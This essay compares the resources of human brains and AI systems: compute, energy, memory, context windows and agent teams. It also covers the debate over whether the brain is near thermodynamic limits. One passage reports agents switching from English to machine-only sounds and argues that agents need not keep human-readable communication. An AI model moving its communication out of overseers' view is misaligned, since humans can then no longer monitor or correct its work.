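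A single chip now exceeds the central figure for the brain, 10^15 FLOP/s. According to NVIDIA, 40,000 of its Rubin processors deliver 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or 4 × 10^15 each. In 4-bit arithmetic, which is often precise enough for running a trained model, each delivers 5 × 10^16. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the Memphis data centre of that name could perform 2.2 × 10^21 8-bit operations a second in August 2026, enough for two million brains at 10^15 each. Epoch AI reports that the record for the largest AI site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

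Colossus 2 draws 946 megawatts, as much power as 47 million brains. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, it delivers 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s per watt. The H100, NVIDIA's leading chip until 2024, delivers up to 1.4 × 10^12, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), so the brain would be about 36 times as efficient. But if 10^13 FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, the H100 is more efficient, whereas if it takes 10^17, the brain is about 3,600 times as efficient.

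Operations per second may also be the wrong thing to compare. Carlsmith points out that memory, and the speed at which data moves between memory and processor, often limit computers more than processing speed does. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store its synapses, so his program regenerated the wiring at every time step.

### What the parameters hold

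A language model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, much as a brain is thought to store what it learns in the strengths of its synapses. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a parameter can hold by training small models on random strings. Random strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them.

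The measurement uses the link between prediction and compression. A string that a model gives probability p can be written in −log₂ p bits. Suppose a random string takes 700 bits to write down, and the trained model gives it a probability of 2^−100. Anyone with the model needs only 100 bits to write it down, so the model must hold the other 600. The experimenters added up these savings over all the strings and kept enlarging the data until the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

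Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only slightly, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. This resembles Sompolinsky's result that a Hopfield network loses little capacity when its connections have only two strengths.

Other set-ups give lower figures. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), *Physics of Language Models*, by Allen-Zhu and Li, found about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found a lower bound of about 2 bits per parameter for small sets of extra parameters added to a trained model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found 0.8 bits per parameter in a test modelled on Morris and colleagues'. The largest model in Morris and colleagues' capacity test had 6.9 million parameters, so applying any of these figures to a model with a trillion parameters is a large extrapolation.

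With that caveat, a trillion parameters at 3.6 bits each would hold 0.45 terabytes. The brain's 50 terabytes is a physical maximum, whereas Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can use to reproduce its data, so the two figures should not be compared directly. The model's physical size is 2 terabytes on disk, at 16 bits per parameter, and the brain's maximum is about 25 times that. For retrievable information, Barrett and van Rossum's model neuron implies about 1.4 terabytes for a brain, about three times the machine's 0.45 terabytes.

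### A window of a million tokens

Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. A model's context window, the amount of input it can take into account at once, is the counterpart of working memory. Several leading models of 2025 had windows of about a million tokens. A person reading at 238 words a minute would need more than 52 hours to read that much, and can keep only three to five chunks in mind at a time.

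However, models use information less reliably as the window fills. Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NoLiMa*, hid one sentence in a long irrelevant text, then asked a question that shared no key words with that sentence. For example, the hidden sentence might place a character's home next to the Semper Opera House, and the question would be which character had been to Dresden. GPT-4o was right 99% of the time when the text had fewer than 1,000 tokens and 70% of the time at 32,000 tokens, a quarter of its window. Newer models may well do better, but a model with a million-token window can't necessarily use all of it reliably.

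Part of the reason probably lies in attention, the operation by which a model draws on earlier tokens. It gives each token a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average. Suppose the relevant token's score is 10 points higher than every other token's. Its weight is then

e^10 / (e^10 + n)

where n is the number of other tokens. That is 96% with 1,000 other tokens, 41% with 32,000 and 2% with a million. Real models have many layers of attention and can learn to give larger gaps in score, so they do better than this. But to hold the same accuracy in a longer text, a model has to separate the relevant token from the rest more sharply. This is a different problem from the binding errors that models make with only a handful of objects.

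Language models write much faster than people. Commercial models typically produce 50 to 200 tokens a second. At four characters per token and one bit per character, each copy of a model produces 200 to 800 bits per second. The same estimate of one bit per character puts a fast typist at ten bits per second.

### Words and bytes

People learn from far fewer words than some artificial models do. Xie and Alanwar estimate that people have heard or read 30 to 400 million words by the age of 20. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that learned from 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. That is between 28,000 and 375,000 times as many words as a person has heard or read by that age.

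The computer scientist Yann LeCun compares the data received by a child and a language model to argue that nobody will reach human-level AI by training on text alone. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun assumes that the two optic nerves together carry about 20 megabytes a second, which comes to about 10^15 bytes. A language model trained on 10^13 tokens at two bytes each receives 2 × 10^13 bytes, so the child has received about 50 times as much data.

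The two comparisons give different results because they measure the child's input at different points. LeCun counts the signal in the optic nerve, nearly all of which repeats what was there a moment earlier. The first comparison counts words, which speakers have already chosen to convey something the listener doesn't know. A high-definition film lasting the child's 16,000 hours, streamed at 5 megabits per second, would come to 36 terabytes, less than twice LeCun's figure for the text. Compressing the text as well would make the film about seven times as large as the text. At ten bits per second, the rate at which adults use information in a task, the same hours come to 72 megabytes, and the model has received about 280,000 times as much data as the child.

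Neither total shows which learner is more efficient, because the two kinds of data also teach different things. Years of looking teach a child how cups fall and how faces move, which people seldom write down, while text holds the results of centuries of other people's observations. Xie and Alanwar give a reason to doubt that the volume of visual data matters much. People born blind learn from language what animals look like, and they agree with sighted people on most points, though not on colour.

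The table collects the figures so far. Most are good only to an order of magnitude.

| Resource | Human brain | Machines, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing speed | 10^13–10^17 FLOP/s probably enough to match it | 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s for one Rubin chip; 2.2 × 10^21 8-bit operations a second at Colossus 2 |
| Power | About 20 watts | 946 megawatts at Colossus 2 |
| Physical storage | At most about 50 terabytes | 2 terabytes for a trillion parameters |
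| Retrievable storage | Perhaps 1.4 terabytes | Perhaps 0.45 terabytes for a trillion parameters |
| Items held in use | Three to five chunks | About a million tokens, used less reliably as the window fills |
| Output | About 10 bits per second | 200–800 bits per second for each copy |
| Words learned from | 30–400 million by age 20 | About 11 trillion |

### Developers, operators and agents in mid-task

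A machine's resource limits constrain different parties at different times, whereas a brain's limits all constrain one animal. Easing the limit on one party can leave the limit on another unchanged.

Developers who train models are limited mainly by computation, and by the chips, electricity and money it requires. Training compute for leading language models has been growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. One of the largest training runs on record, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI data in *Power & grid demand*. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for 20 years would perform about 6 × 10^23 operations, roughly 800 times fewer.

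A finished language model uses computation for every token it processes. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, and generating text takes about two. Training on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs as many operations as generating 45 trillion with the same model, and a popular service can pass that total. This affects what developers build. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that a fixed amount of training computation produces the best model when there are about 20 tokens for every parameter. Meta deliberately trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on far more, nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, because a small model needs less computation for every query.

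The operator's limit is easing quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

An agent in the middle of a task, such as repairing a program, has to work with a model whose parameters are fixed and a context window that fills up as it works. It may also have a deadline or a spending cap. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, counts runaway resource consumption among the recurring failures of such systems. He argues that an operating system can cap an ordinary program's memory or time, but has no way to represent what the program is for or whether continuing is worth the resources. He wants resource budgets tied to an agent's goals, an idea close to resource rationality.

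*Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) studies agents that control how often they make decisions, and suggests giving them other ways to adjust their own computing. It stipulates that choosing how much to compute must take far less computation than the agent normally uses to choose an action. People face a similar constraint, since deciding how long to think about a question also takes time, and should take less time than the thinking itself.

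### What copying changes

Machines escape Griffiths's third limit, communication, more completely than the others. A trillion-parameter model that takes up two terabytes can be copied over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection in under three minutes, and the copy contains everything the original learned. Zheng and Meister estimate that a person learns about 4 gigabytes in a lifetime. Passing that on at ten bits per second would take another lifetime.

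Copies can also pool experience while they learn. In training, thousands of chips each work on a different batch of text, calculate how the parameters should change, and combine the results, so every copy learns from every batch. This is how one model learns from 11 trillion words, which would take a person about 90,000 years to read at 238 words a minute.

Once training stops, however, the copies mostly share what they learn as people do, by writing it down. Two agents running the same model start with the same knowledge, but each holds what it finds during its work in its own context window. To use the other's findings, an agent usually has to read a message about them, which takes up room in its own window. If every member of a ten-agent team writes a 5,000-token report for all the others, each agent reads 45,000 tokens. In a team of 100, each reads 495,000, about half of a million-token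 window, before doing any work. Teams of agents therefore need summaries, managers and divisions of labour for much the same reason as human organisations do, although agents read and write far faster.

Copies of an agent can agree on a wrong answer because their identical parameters lead them to make many of the same mistakes. Averaging their answers reduces only the errors that differ between copies, just as averaging across noisy neurons reduces only the noise they don't share.

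Agents may not need to keep using human language. Xie and Alanwar describe a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents discovered they were both machines and switched from English to modem-like sounds that no person could follow. They argue that machines have no reason to talk in a code designed for a listener who takes in ten bits per second, and that some models already do better on certain tasks when they reason in images or internal states instead of words. But people can't read what a system is doing when it works this way. If developers insist on being able to read it, agents will keep exchanging text because of the limits of their human supervisors rather than any limit on the machines.

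### Does the length of reasoning track difficulty?

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The amount they write largely determines their test-time compute, the computation a trained model uses to answer one question. An agent that used its compute well would write more when a question was hard and the answer mattered.

Models write longer reasoning for harder problems, at least over an ordinary range of difficulty. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) compared people and models on seven kinds of reasoning task. The models wrote more reasoning on problems that took people longer, both within a task and between tasks.

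In *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), the relation between a problem's difficulty and the length of a model's reasoning did not hold at the extremes. The paper tested models on puzzles that could be enlarged step by step, such as the Tower of Hanoi, where moving n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves. On easy puzzles, models often found the right solution early and then went on exploring wrong ones. As the puzzles grew, the reasoning first became longer, then shortened near the size at which the models began to fail, although they had plenty of tokens left. Critics replied that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution and that writing out thousands of moves could exceed the length allowed for an answer. In such cases, stopping early might be sensible.

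More reasoning can even make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models very simple questions with distracting details. For example, they asked how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange has, but added an irrelevant probability about the variety of apple. The longer Claude models of the time reasoned, the more likely the details were to mislead them.

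Resource rationality predicts that an agent will overthink if nothing penalizes it for using more computation. Many reasoning models learn mainly from rewards for correct answers, with little or no penalty for length. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time after 200 tokens and 91% after 2,000. The extra tokens yield one more correct answer per hundred questions, so each additional correct answer takes 180,000 tokens. That would be worthwhile for a medical diagnosis and wasteful for a spelling query, but training only for correctness gives the model no incentive to treat the two differently. Developers now commonly offer an "effort" setting that lets the user make this tradeoff, which works only if the user can judge how much thought a question deserves. More thought is sometimes also cheaper, as it was for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

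### Spending experiments well

AI research is a good test of how machines use a scarce resource, because experiments tie up expensive chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) sets eight open-ended research tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The AI system or person being tested could only design experiments and interpret the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, ran the experiments. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip and 120 hours of elapsed time. Reasoning between experiments didn't count towards the 40 hours.

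The experimenters compared attempts by how much computing each needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score that the model reached in 10, the model counted as twice as efficient. They recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best expert attempt at each task as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because the ratio varies greatly between tasks. An average attempt by the model cost $282, including the chip and the coding agent, compared with $9,123 for a person.

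Since December 2025, the efficiency of AI models has doubled about every three months, while the quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only about every 15 months.

The more an earlier model, Opus 5.0, reasoned, the less experimental computing it needed. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested a version that had to keep reasoning while an experiment ran, until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. This version began to write down numerical predictions before seeing results and to set conditions for abandoning an experiment. It was 1.38 times as efficient as the normal version at maximum effort and cost 53% more, but the interval, 0.86 to 2.18, includes no improvement. Predicting results saves computing because experiments with foreseeable outcomes aren't worth running.

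The agents did not always use their resources well. The best human researchers first measured how much a result varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run, so it was more likely to mistake luck for progress. None of the 540 submissions by 18 models, and none of the human experts' submissions, contained a component that was new to the literature, so the tasks may reward careful adaptation more than invention.

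The test probably favours the models because its scoring was quick and reliable, which is unusual in research. When the experimenters hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The experts' standard came from the version with the scoring method visible, so these figures understate how the models would compare with people who also could not see it.

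Models with a tight limit on experiments therefore come to plan, predict and abandon unpromising attempts, as people do. But the limit comes from the task rather than the models themselves, as in the ARC-AGI-3 games. The same models could use as many reasoning tokens as time allowed, and they used them to make up for their shortage of chip hours.

Limited storage can also affect what a model learns. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. With more data, they memorised less and relied more on general patterns. An 8-billion-parameter model could memorise at most about 3.6 gigabytes, but its training text comes to about 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times as much. It can do well on so much text only by finding what the passages have in common. This is perhaps the clearest case of a limit, here storage relative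 to the amount of data, producing a general ability in a machine.

### The big world hypothesis

Even a larger machine may have too few resources if they are small relative to what there is to learn. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, who work on reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), argued this in 2024, calling it the big world hypothesis. The hypothesis is that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment (*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Such an agent can't represent the best policy even with unlimited data (Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed*). Javed and Sutton argue that more computing power doesn't close the gap, because the world grows more complex at the same time. An agent that trades shares, for instance, faces other traders whose computers have improved as well.

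A small agent should keep learning even if the world's rules never change. Suppose an agent can store only one number and has to predict each day's temperature in a place where the seasonal average swings 10 degrees above and below the yearly mean, and daily temperatures vary by about 2 degrees around that average. If the agent always predicts the yearly mean, its typical error is about 7 degrees. If it predicts that each day will be the same as the day before, the error is about 3 degrees. An agent that can store a whole calendar of averages could learn them once, stop learning, and have a typical error of only about 2 degrees. The small agent has to track the seasons because it can't store them. Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *The Need for a Big World Simulator* that a small agent in a much bigger world cannot store everything there is to learn about it.

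As a matter of logic, no agent that is part of the world can have a complete model of it, because the model would have to include the agent, and therefore the model itself, in full detail. *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarizes the point: "An agent can't fit inside its own head." This shows only that some detail must be missing, and an agent without a perfect account of its own circuits might still predict everything it needs to.

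In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) use a proof to argue that an agent of any size is limited, because the environment that contains it is larger. They describe the agent as a small program running inside a larger computation that can simulate any algorithm, such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple local rules. They also show that an agent that stops learning does worse than it could. This result depends on the goal they chose, interactivity, which rewards behaviour that becomes ever more complex while remaining predictable from the agent's past. An agent meant only to keep a room at 20 degrees could stop learning quite early.

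The main rival view is the platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as models grow and learn to solve more tasks, fewer internal descriptions of the world will work for every task, so large models should converge on the same one. If that description is compact enough, a big model could learn it once and apply it in new situations without further training. Each hypothesis could be right about different things. The laws of motion stay the same and fit in a short description, which isn't true of prices, news and software.

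Current practice is a compromise between fixed parameters and continued learning. Developers train a model once on a vast amount of text, then leave its parameters fixed for months while it takes in new facts through its context window. It has to start again for every new task unless somebody saves notes from the last one. If Javed and Sutton are right, larger models with fixed parameters should keep falling behind agents that go on learning, even when both have the same computing power. In Lewandowski and colleagues' simulations, however, standard deep networks struggled to keep adapting, and only a simplified linear kind improved steadily as it grew.

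## How close the brain is to physical limits, and what that means for machines

An agent that needs more computing power also needs more energy, unless its chips become more efficient. Physics limits how efficient they can get, and some writers on AI have argued that the brain already works close to the limit. If they are right, machines that match the brain's efficiency will have little room to improve on it.

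### Erasing a bit releases heat

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that a computer must release heat whenever it erases information. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and the computer resets it to 0 whatever it held before. Two possible states have become one. The basic laws of physics do not let different states of the world merge, so the lost difference has to end up in the random motion of the surroundings. That takes at least

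E = kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this comes to 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit. A brain using 20 watts could therefore pay for about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. Erasing one bit a second at each of its 10^14 synapses would take less than a millionth of a watt. The principle is still somewhat disputed, according to *Landauer's Principle* (2016), but both sides of the argument about brains accept it.

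Ordinary arithmetic erases information. Someone who adds 3 and 4 and keeps only the 7 can no longer tell whether the numbers were 3 and 4 or 2 and 5. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to undo every step, would erase nothing, so the limit would not apply to it. Reversible computing is hard because the machine has to store its intermediate results or run the calculation backwards to clear them, and errors build up unless it erases them.

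The limit also sets no minimum energy for moving a bit. The physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023) that the Earth carries every library on it around the sun using roughly no energy. Real wires and axons do lose energy, but the amount depends on how they work.

### Cannell's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, claimed in 2021 that the brain is about a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, disagreed and argued in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that the brain is probably within a factor of ten or so of the limit for a computer of its size.

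Cannell argues that a bit needs enough energy to be reliable, because heat makes small components jitter. The chance that this jitter flips a bit protected by an energy E is about e^(−E/kT). If E is only kT ln 2, the Landauer limit, that chance is one half, which makes the bit useless. At room temperature, the chance falls to 2% at a tenth of an electronvolt and to about one in 10^17 at one electronvolt (1.6 × 10^-19 joules, more than 50 times the Landauer limit). Cannell concludes that useful bits need between 0.1 and 1 electronvolt.

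The next step concerns synapses. Cannell treats a synapse as a device that multiplies the incoming signal by its own strength, using a crowd of charged particles whose number represents the answer. A crowd of N particles can represent about log₂ N bits, minus the entropy of the random variation in how many of them respond. With the error rate Cannell assumes for each particle, 6%, this works out at

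precision in bits ≈ ½ log₂ N

so each extra bit takes four times as many particles. Cannell assumes eight bits, which takes about 65,000 particles. At a little under 0.1 electronvolts each, one multiplication uses some 6,000 electronvolts, over 300,000 times the Landauer limit. With 10^14 such operations a second, the brain would need at least 0.1 watts for its synapses, and Cannell's upper estimate is 1 watt. The predicted number of particles also matches estimates of how many ions cross the membrane when a synapse transmits.

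Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, where moving a bit from one tile to the next takes up to an electronvolt. The brain's axons and dendrites have a total length of several hundred thousand kilometres, so if they carry ten bits a second on average, signalling along them needs about a watt. The power the brain actually uses for signalling is within about a factor of ten of that.

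Cannell also explains why the brain is so slow. The power a computer needs grows in proportion to how often its parts switch, so a machine as efficient as the brain but a thousand times faster would need 10 kilowatts, compared with Cannell's figure of 10 watts for the brain. On this account, evolution used a small energy budget for a huge, slow memory because that was more useful than a small, fast one.

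Cannell argues that chips are approaching the same limits, and that the graphics processors of 2021 were within a factor of 10 to 100 of them. If the brain were a million times less efficient than it could be, engineers who had matched it could still improve hardware a millionfold. That would take about two decades at the usual rate, but AI systems designing their own chips might do it in a very short time. If the brain is near the physical limits, matching it uses up most of the available improvement, and a sudden leap past human ability is less likely. In a later discussion, Cannell still forecast transformative, mostly smooth progress until around 2048.

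Assuming an 8-bit multiplication for every spike looks too generous to the brain. Bartol's estimate for a synapse in the rat hippocampus was 4.7 bits, which by Cannell's formula takes about 700 particles, a hundredth of the number needed for 8 bits. Cannell replies that the most precise synapses dominate the average. But many spikes release no transmitter, and by Bartol's calculation a neuron would need hundreds of spikes to read a synapse's strength to 4.7 bits.

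The wiring estimate has a similar problem, because it assumes that a neuron sends ten bits a second. At the firing rates the human cortex can sustain, a neuron sends perhaps 0.2 to 2, which cuts the minimum from 1 watt to between 0.02 and 0.2 watts. Levy and Calvert estimated that communication in the cortex alone uses 3.5 watts. So even if Cannell's model of wires is right, the brain uses roughly 20 to 200 times the minimum power.

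### What the physics allows

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a 2023 post by the blogger DaemonicSigil, rejects the model itself. Its first objection, about reliability, is that protecting a bit with an energy barrier of one electronvolt does not mean losing an electronvolt each time the bit is erased.

Imagine a particle that can sit in either of two wells, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. To erase the bit, lower the wall between the wells and slowly raise the energy of well 1. While the well is still low, the particle often happens to be in it and has to be lifted too. Once the well is high, the particle has almost certainly slipped across to well 0, and raising an empty well takes no energy. At height ε the chance that the particle is still there is 1/(1 + e^(ε/kT)), so the average work of raising the well to a height E is

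W = ∫₀ᴱ dε / (1 + e^(ε/kT)) = kT ln 2 − kT ln(1 + e^(−E/kT))

For a height of one electronvolt, the last term is negligible. The erasure fails about once in 10^17 attempts and still uses no more than kT ln 2 on average.

Boyd, Riechers and Crutchfield (2020), in *Refining Landauer's Stack*, analysed erasure procedures whose steps look the same forwards and backwards. These procedures lose far more energy than Landauer's bound, and the loss grows without limit as errors vanish, so they recommend developing procedures that are not symmetrical in time. The procedure with two wells is one of those, but it is slow, and the machinery that moves the wells also uses energy. Today's chips throw away the whole energy of each signal, so Cannell's figure describes them fairly, even though physics doesn't require them to lose that much.

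DaemonicSigil also objects that a computer doesn't have to multiply with a crowd of particles. A digital multiplication that erased both of its 8-bit inputs would need at least 16 × 0.02 = 0.32 electronvolts, nearly 20,000 times less than Cannell's 6,000. As Cannell replied, no conventional multiplier could get close to that, because it also creates and discards many intermediate bits and has to move them between its parts. Still, the lower minimum shows that the 6,000 applies to one way of multiplying, not to multiplication in general.

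Cannell replied that the argument had only ever concerned conventional, irreversible computers, the kind people know how to build, and agreed to say "limits for conventional computation" in future. This matters because, unlike a law of thermodynamics, a limit on conventional computers doesn't apply to other kinds of machine.

### The prize contest

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel found Cannell's analysis impressive but could not judge it, so in 2023 he posted *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. He offered to reward entries that advanced the technical debate, whichever side they took. He was not yet convinced by DaemonicSigil's post, which seemed to him to fall back on exotic reversible machines.

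The most useful entry dealt with an ordinary cable. Cannell's model implies that sending a bit along a wire must lose at least about 10 femtojoules (10^-14 joules) per millimetre. A contestant called spxtr tested this on 100 metres of commercial coaxial cable, using Shannon's formula for capacity. Put 1 watt of signal in at one end, with a bandwidth of 5 gigahertz, and about 0.08 watts comes out at the other. The cable's thermal noise is only about 3 × 10^-11 watts, so the capacity is

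5 × 10^9 × log₂(0.08 / (3 × 10^-11)) ≈ 1.6 × 10^11 bits per second

The cable loses 0.92 watts, or about 6 × 10^-12 joules per bit. That is 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, more than 150 times below the supposed minimum. Cables as thick as a finger could not be packed into a chip, but if the minimum were a law of physics, it would apply to them too.

Byrnes explained that the wires in chips lose so much more energy because they run at the same voltage as the transistors. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, while a signal on a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to stand out from the noise. The energy lost in charging a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so the wires lose about (500/0.7)², or half a million, times more than they have to. Byrnes describes several possible remedies, such as tiny converters that raise the voltage just before each transistor,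 or switches that work at a millivolt. They all seem physically sound to him, but he doesn't expect them in commercial chips soon.

The discussion drew more than 100 comments. In July 2023 Gietelink Oldenziel announced four winners, Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Ege Erdil, who received $150 each, partly paid by Cannell himself. Gietelink Oldenziel wrote in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* that he had become "much more skeptical" of Cannell's view and that the tile model was probably invalid, though he still found many of the points about design trade-offs sensible. He called his assessment a layman's, and the prizes were for contributing to the argument, so the contest is weak evidence by itself, while the cable calculation is stronger because anyone can repeat it.

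How close the brain is to physical limits depends partly on what a synapse computes, which remained unsettled. One commenter argued that the brain could hardly be near a thermodynamic limit, because a single spike moves about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules and thousands of ions, and pumping each of them back is irreversible. Cannell replied that a synapse also stores its strength and updates it as it learns, and that doing this precisely takes many particles. If synapses do something closer to a yes-or-no operation, most of the energy spent moving those particles is wasted. Levy and Calvert's estimate that a neuron's computation falls short of the ideal by a factor of about 10^8 depends on a similar choice about what to count.

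### Constraints that engineers do not share

Even if Cannell is right that no conventional computer could do the brain's job much more efficiently on the same power, that limit applies only to a computer that must run on 10 or 20 watts, stay at blood temperature and fit through a birth canal. Engineers face none of these constraints. By Cannell's figures, a 10-kilowatt machine could think a thousand times faster than a person, provided that it keeps its memory next to its processors, as the brain does. That is little more power than a large electric oven uses, and far less than a data centre uses.

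Biological brains could be more capable than ours. In the discussion under the contest announcement, Byrnes imagined warehouses of living brains in vats, each much larger than a person could carry on the savannah and cooled with liquid at 1°C. He expected their size to make them smarter than people, even with the same kind of cells working at the same efficiency. Cannell objected that such brains would take too long to train.

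Byrnes also doubts that efficiency matters much. A machine that drew a thousand times the brain's power would need 20 kilowatts, which at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs $2 an hour, well below the minimum wage where he lives. The argument has a limit, because a machine using ten times as much power as that would cost $20 an hour for electricity alone.

Cannell accepted most of this but replied that the world's electricity output, which he put at under 5 terawatts, could run only 250 million such machines. He added that efficiency is crucial for robots, which have to carry their power supply. Both men thought chips would run short long before electricity did. The 946 megawatts of Colossus 2 would run about 47,000 of these machines at 20 kilowatts each, enough to staff a very large research laboratory.

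### Fetching costs more than adding

In both computer chips and the cortex, moving information uses far more energy than computing with it. On a modern chip, according to figures cited in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules, some 200,000 times the Landauer limit for the 32 bits it erases. Fetching the two numbers from distant memory takes about 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much as adding them. In the cortex, Levy and Calvert estimate that communication uses 35 times as much energy as computation. The two ratios measure different things, since the chip figure is for a single memory fetch, but in both systems the largest energy savings come from moving less information.

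The brain stores each synapse's strength in the synapse that uses it, so only the neurons' outputs have to travel. A graphics processor keeps most of a model's parameters in separate memory chips and has to load them from there. Cannell estimated that reading a brain-sized set of parameters once, which means moving 10^15 bits about 3 centimetres, takes almost 3 kilojoules. Doing so 100 times a second would draw 300 kilowatts. Operators avoid most of this by using each parameter for many calculations every time it is loaded. A thousand copies of the model working on different questions can share each load, which reduces the power needed to move parameters to 300 watts per copy. Conventional chips are therefore better suited to running many copies of a model at once than to running a single very fast one.

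Dendrites offer another way to reduce communication. Each branch of a neuron's dendrites can process its own inputs before the cell sends out one combined signal. Wu and colleagues built image-recognition networks from similarly branched units. With only a quarter as many units sending signals onward, these networks did about as well as standard networks of equal size. They did not learn more than standard networks with the same number of parameters, so dendrites seem to help mainly by reducing communication. Limited capacity for communication has shaped the brain's structure here, and since chips have the same limit, engineers may want to copy the solution.

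### How much room is left

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives rough estimates of how much chips could improve, starting from about 10^13 operations per joule. The Landauer limit allows about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule at room temperature. If an 8-bit operation erases about ten bits, the ceiling is 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, about three million times the starting figure. Current chipmaking methods, however, leave room for only about a 200-fold improvement.

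That is close to Cannell's estimate that chips were within a factor of 10 to 100 of their practical limits. People who disagree about the thermodynamic argument can therefore agree about hardware over the next several years. They differ over whether engineers, or AI systems doing engineering, will find a way past conventional chips, which can't be determined from thermodynamics.

Software has no comparable ceiling. Forethought estimates that training could become about a trillion times more efficient. Matching the brain's efficiency would account for a factor of 100,000, since a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations and a future model is assumed to need 10^29. The rest, a factor of between 10^4 and 10^10, is a guess at how far better data and algorithms could improve on the brain. The first factor depends heavily on the assumed model, and would be only about 500 for Grok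 4. The second is mostly judgement, and Forethought describes the whole exercise as a rough research note.

Recent systems have gained a great deal from software. Between 2023 and 2025, the price of a given level of performance fell tenfold, while the energy efficiency of leading chips only about doubled. Cheaper chips and thinner profit margins explain some of the difference, but better-trained and smaller models probably explain much of it. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 also came from a change in how it kept its earlier reasoning, not from better hardware.

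Cannell also argues that the brain's software may be near a limit, though he calls this argument softer and less quantitative. Evolution tuned the brain's learning methods over the same period as its hardware, so if the hardware is near a limit, the methods may be too. His best evidence comes from vision. Artificial networks trained on natural images develop features much like those in the visual cortex, and people recognise an object within a few dozen steps of neural processing. This is reasonable evidence for vision, an ability that evolution refined over hundreds of millions of years.

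The case that the brain is near physical limits is much weaker for abilities that people acquired recently. Cannell grants that brains are inefficient at multiplying large numbers. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano as saying that a program with a "brain" much smaller than an insect's can play chess better than any human. By Byrnes's estimate, a superhuman chess network has under 50 million parameters, whereas a honey bee has about a billion synapses. Christiano thought that science makes better use of a human brain than chess does, but that nobody knew how much better. If science and engineering are more like chess than like vision, machines could far surpass people at them on hardware no better than the brain.

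Carlsmith writes in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, that even once enough computing power exists for a task, the question of when anyone will write software that can do it remains "wide open". Single chips have already passed Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden estimate a roughly 60% chance that, once AI systems can do software research themselves, improvements in software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into a much shorter time. Their estimate depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and very little on the efficiency of neurons.
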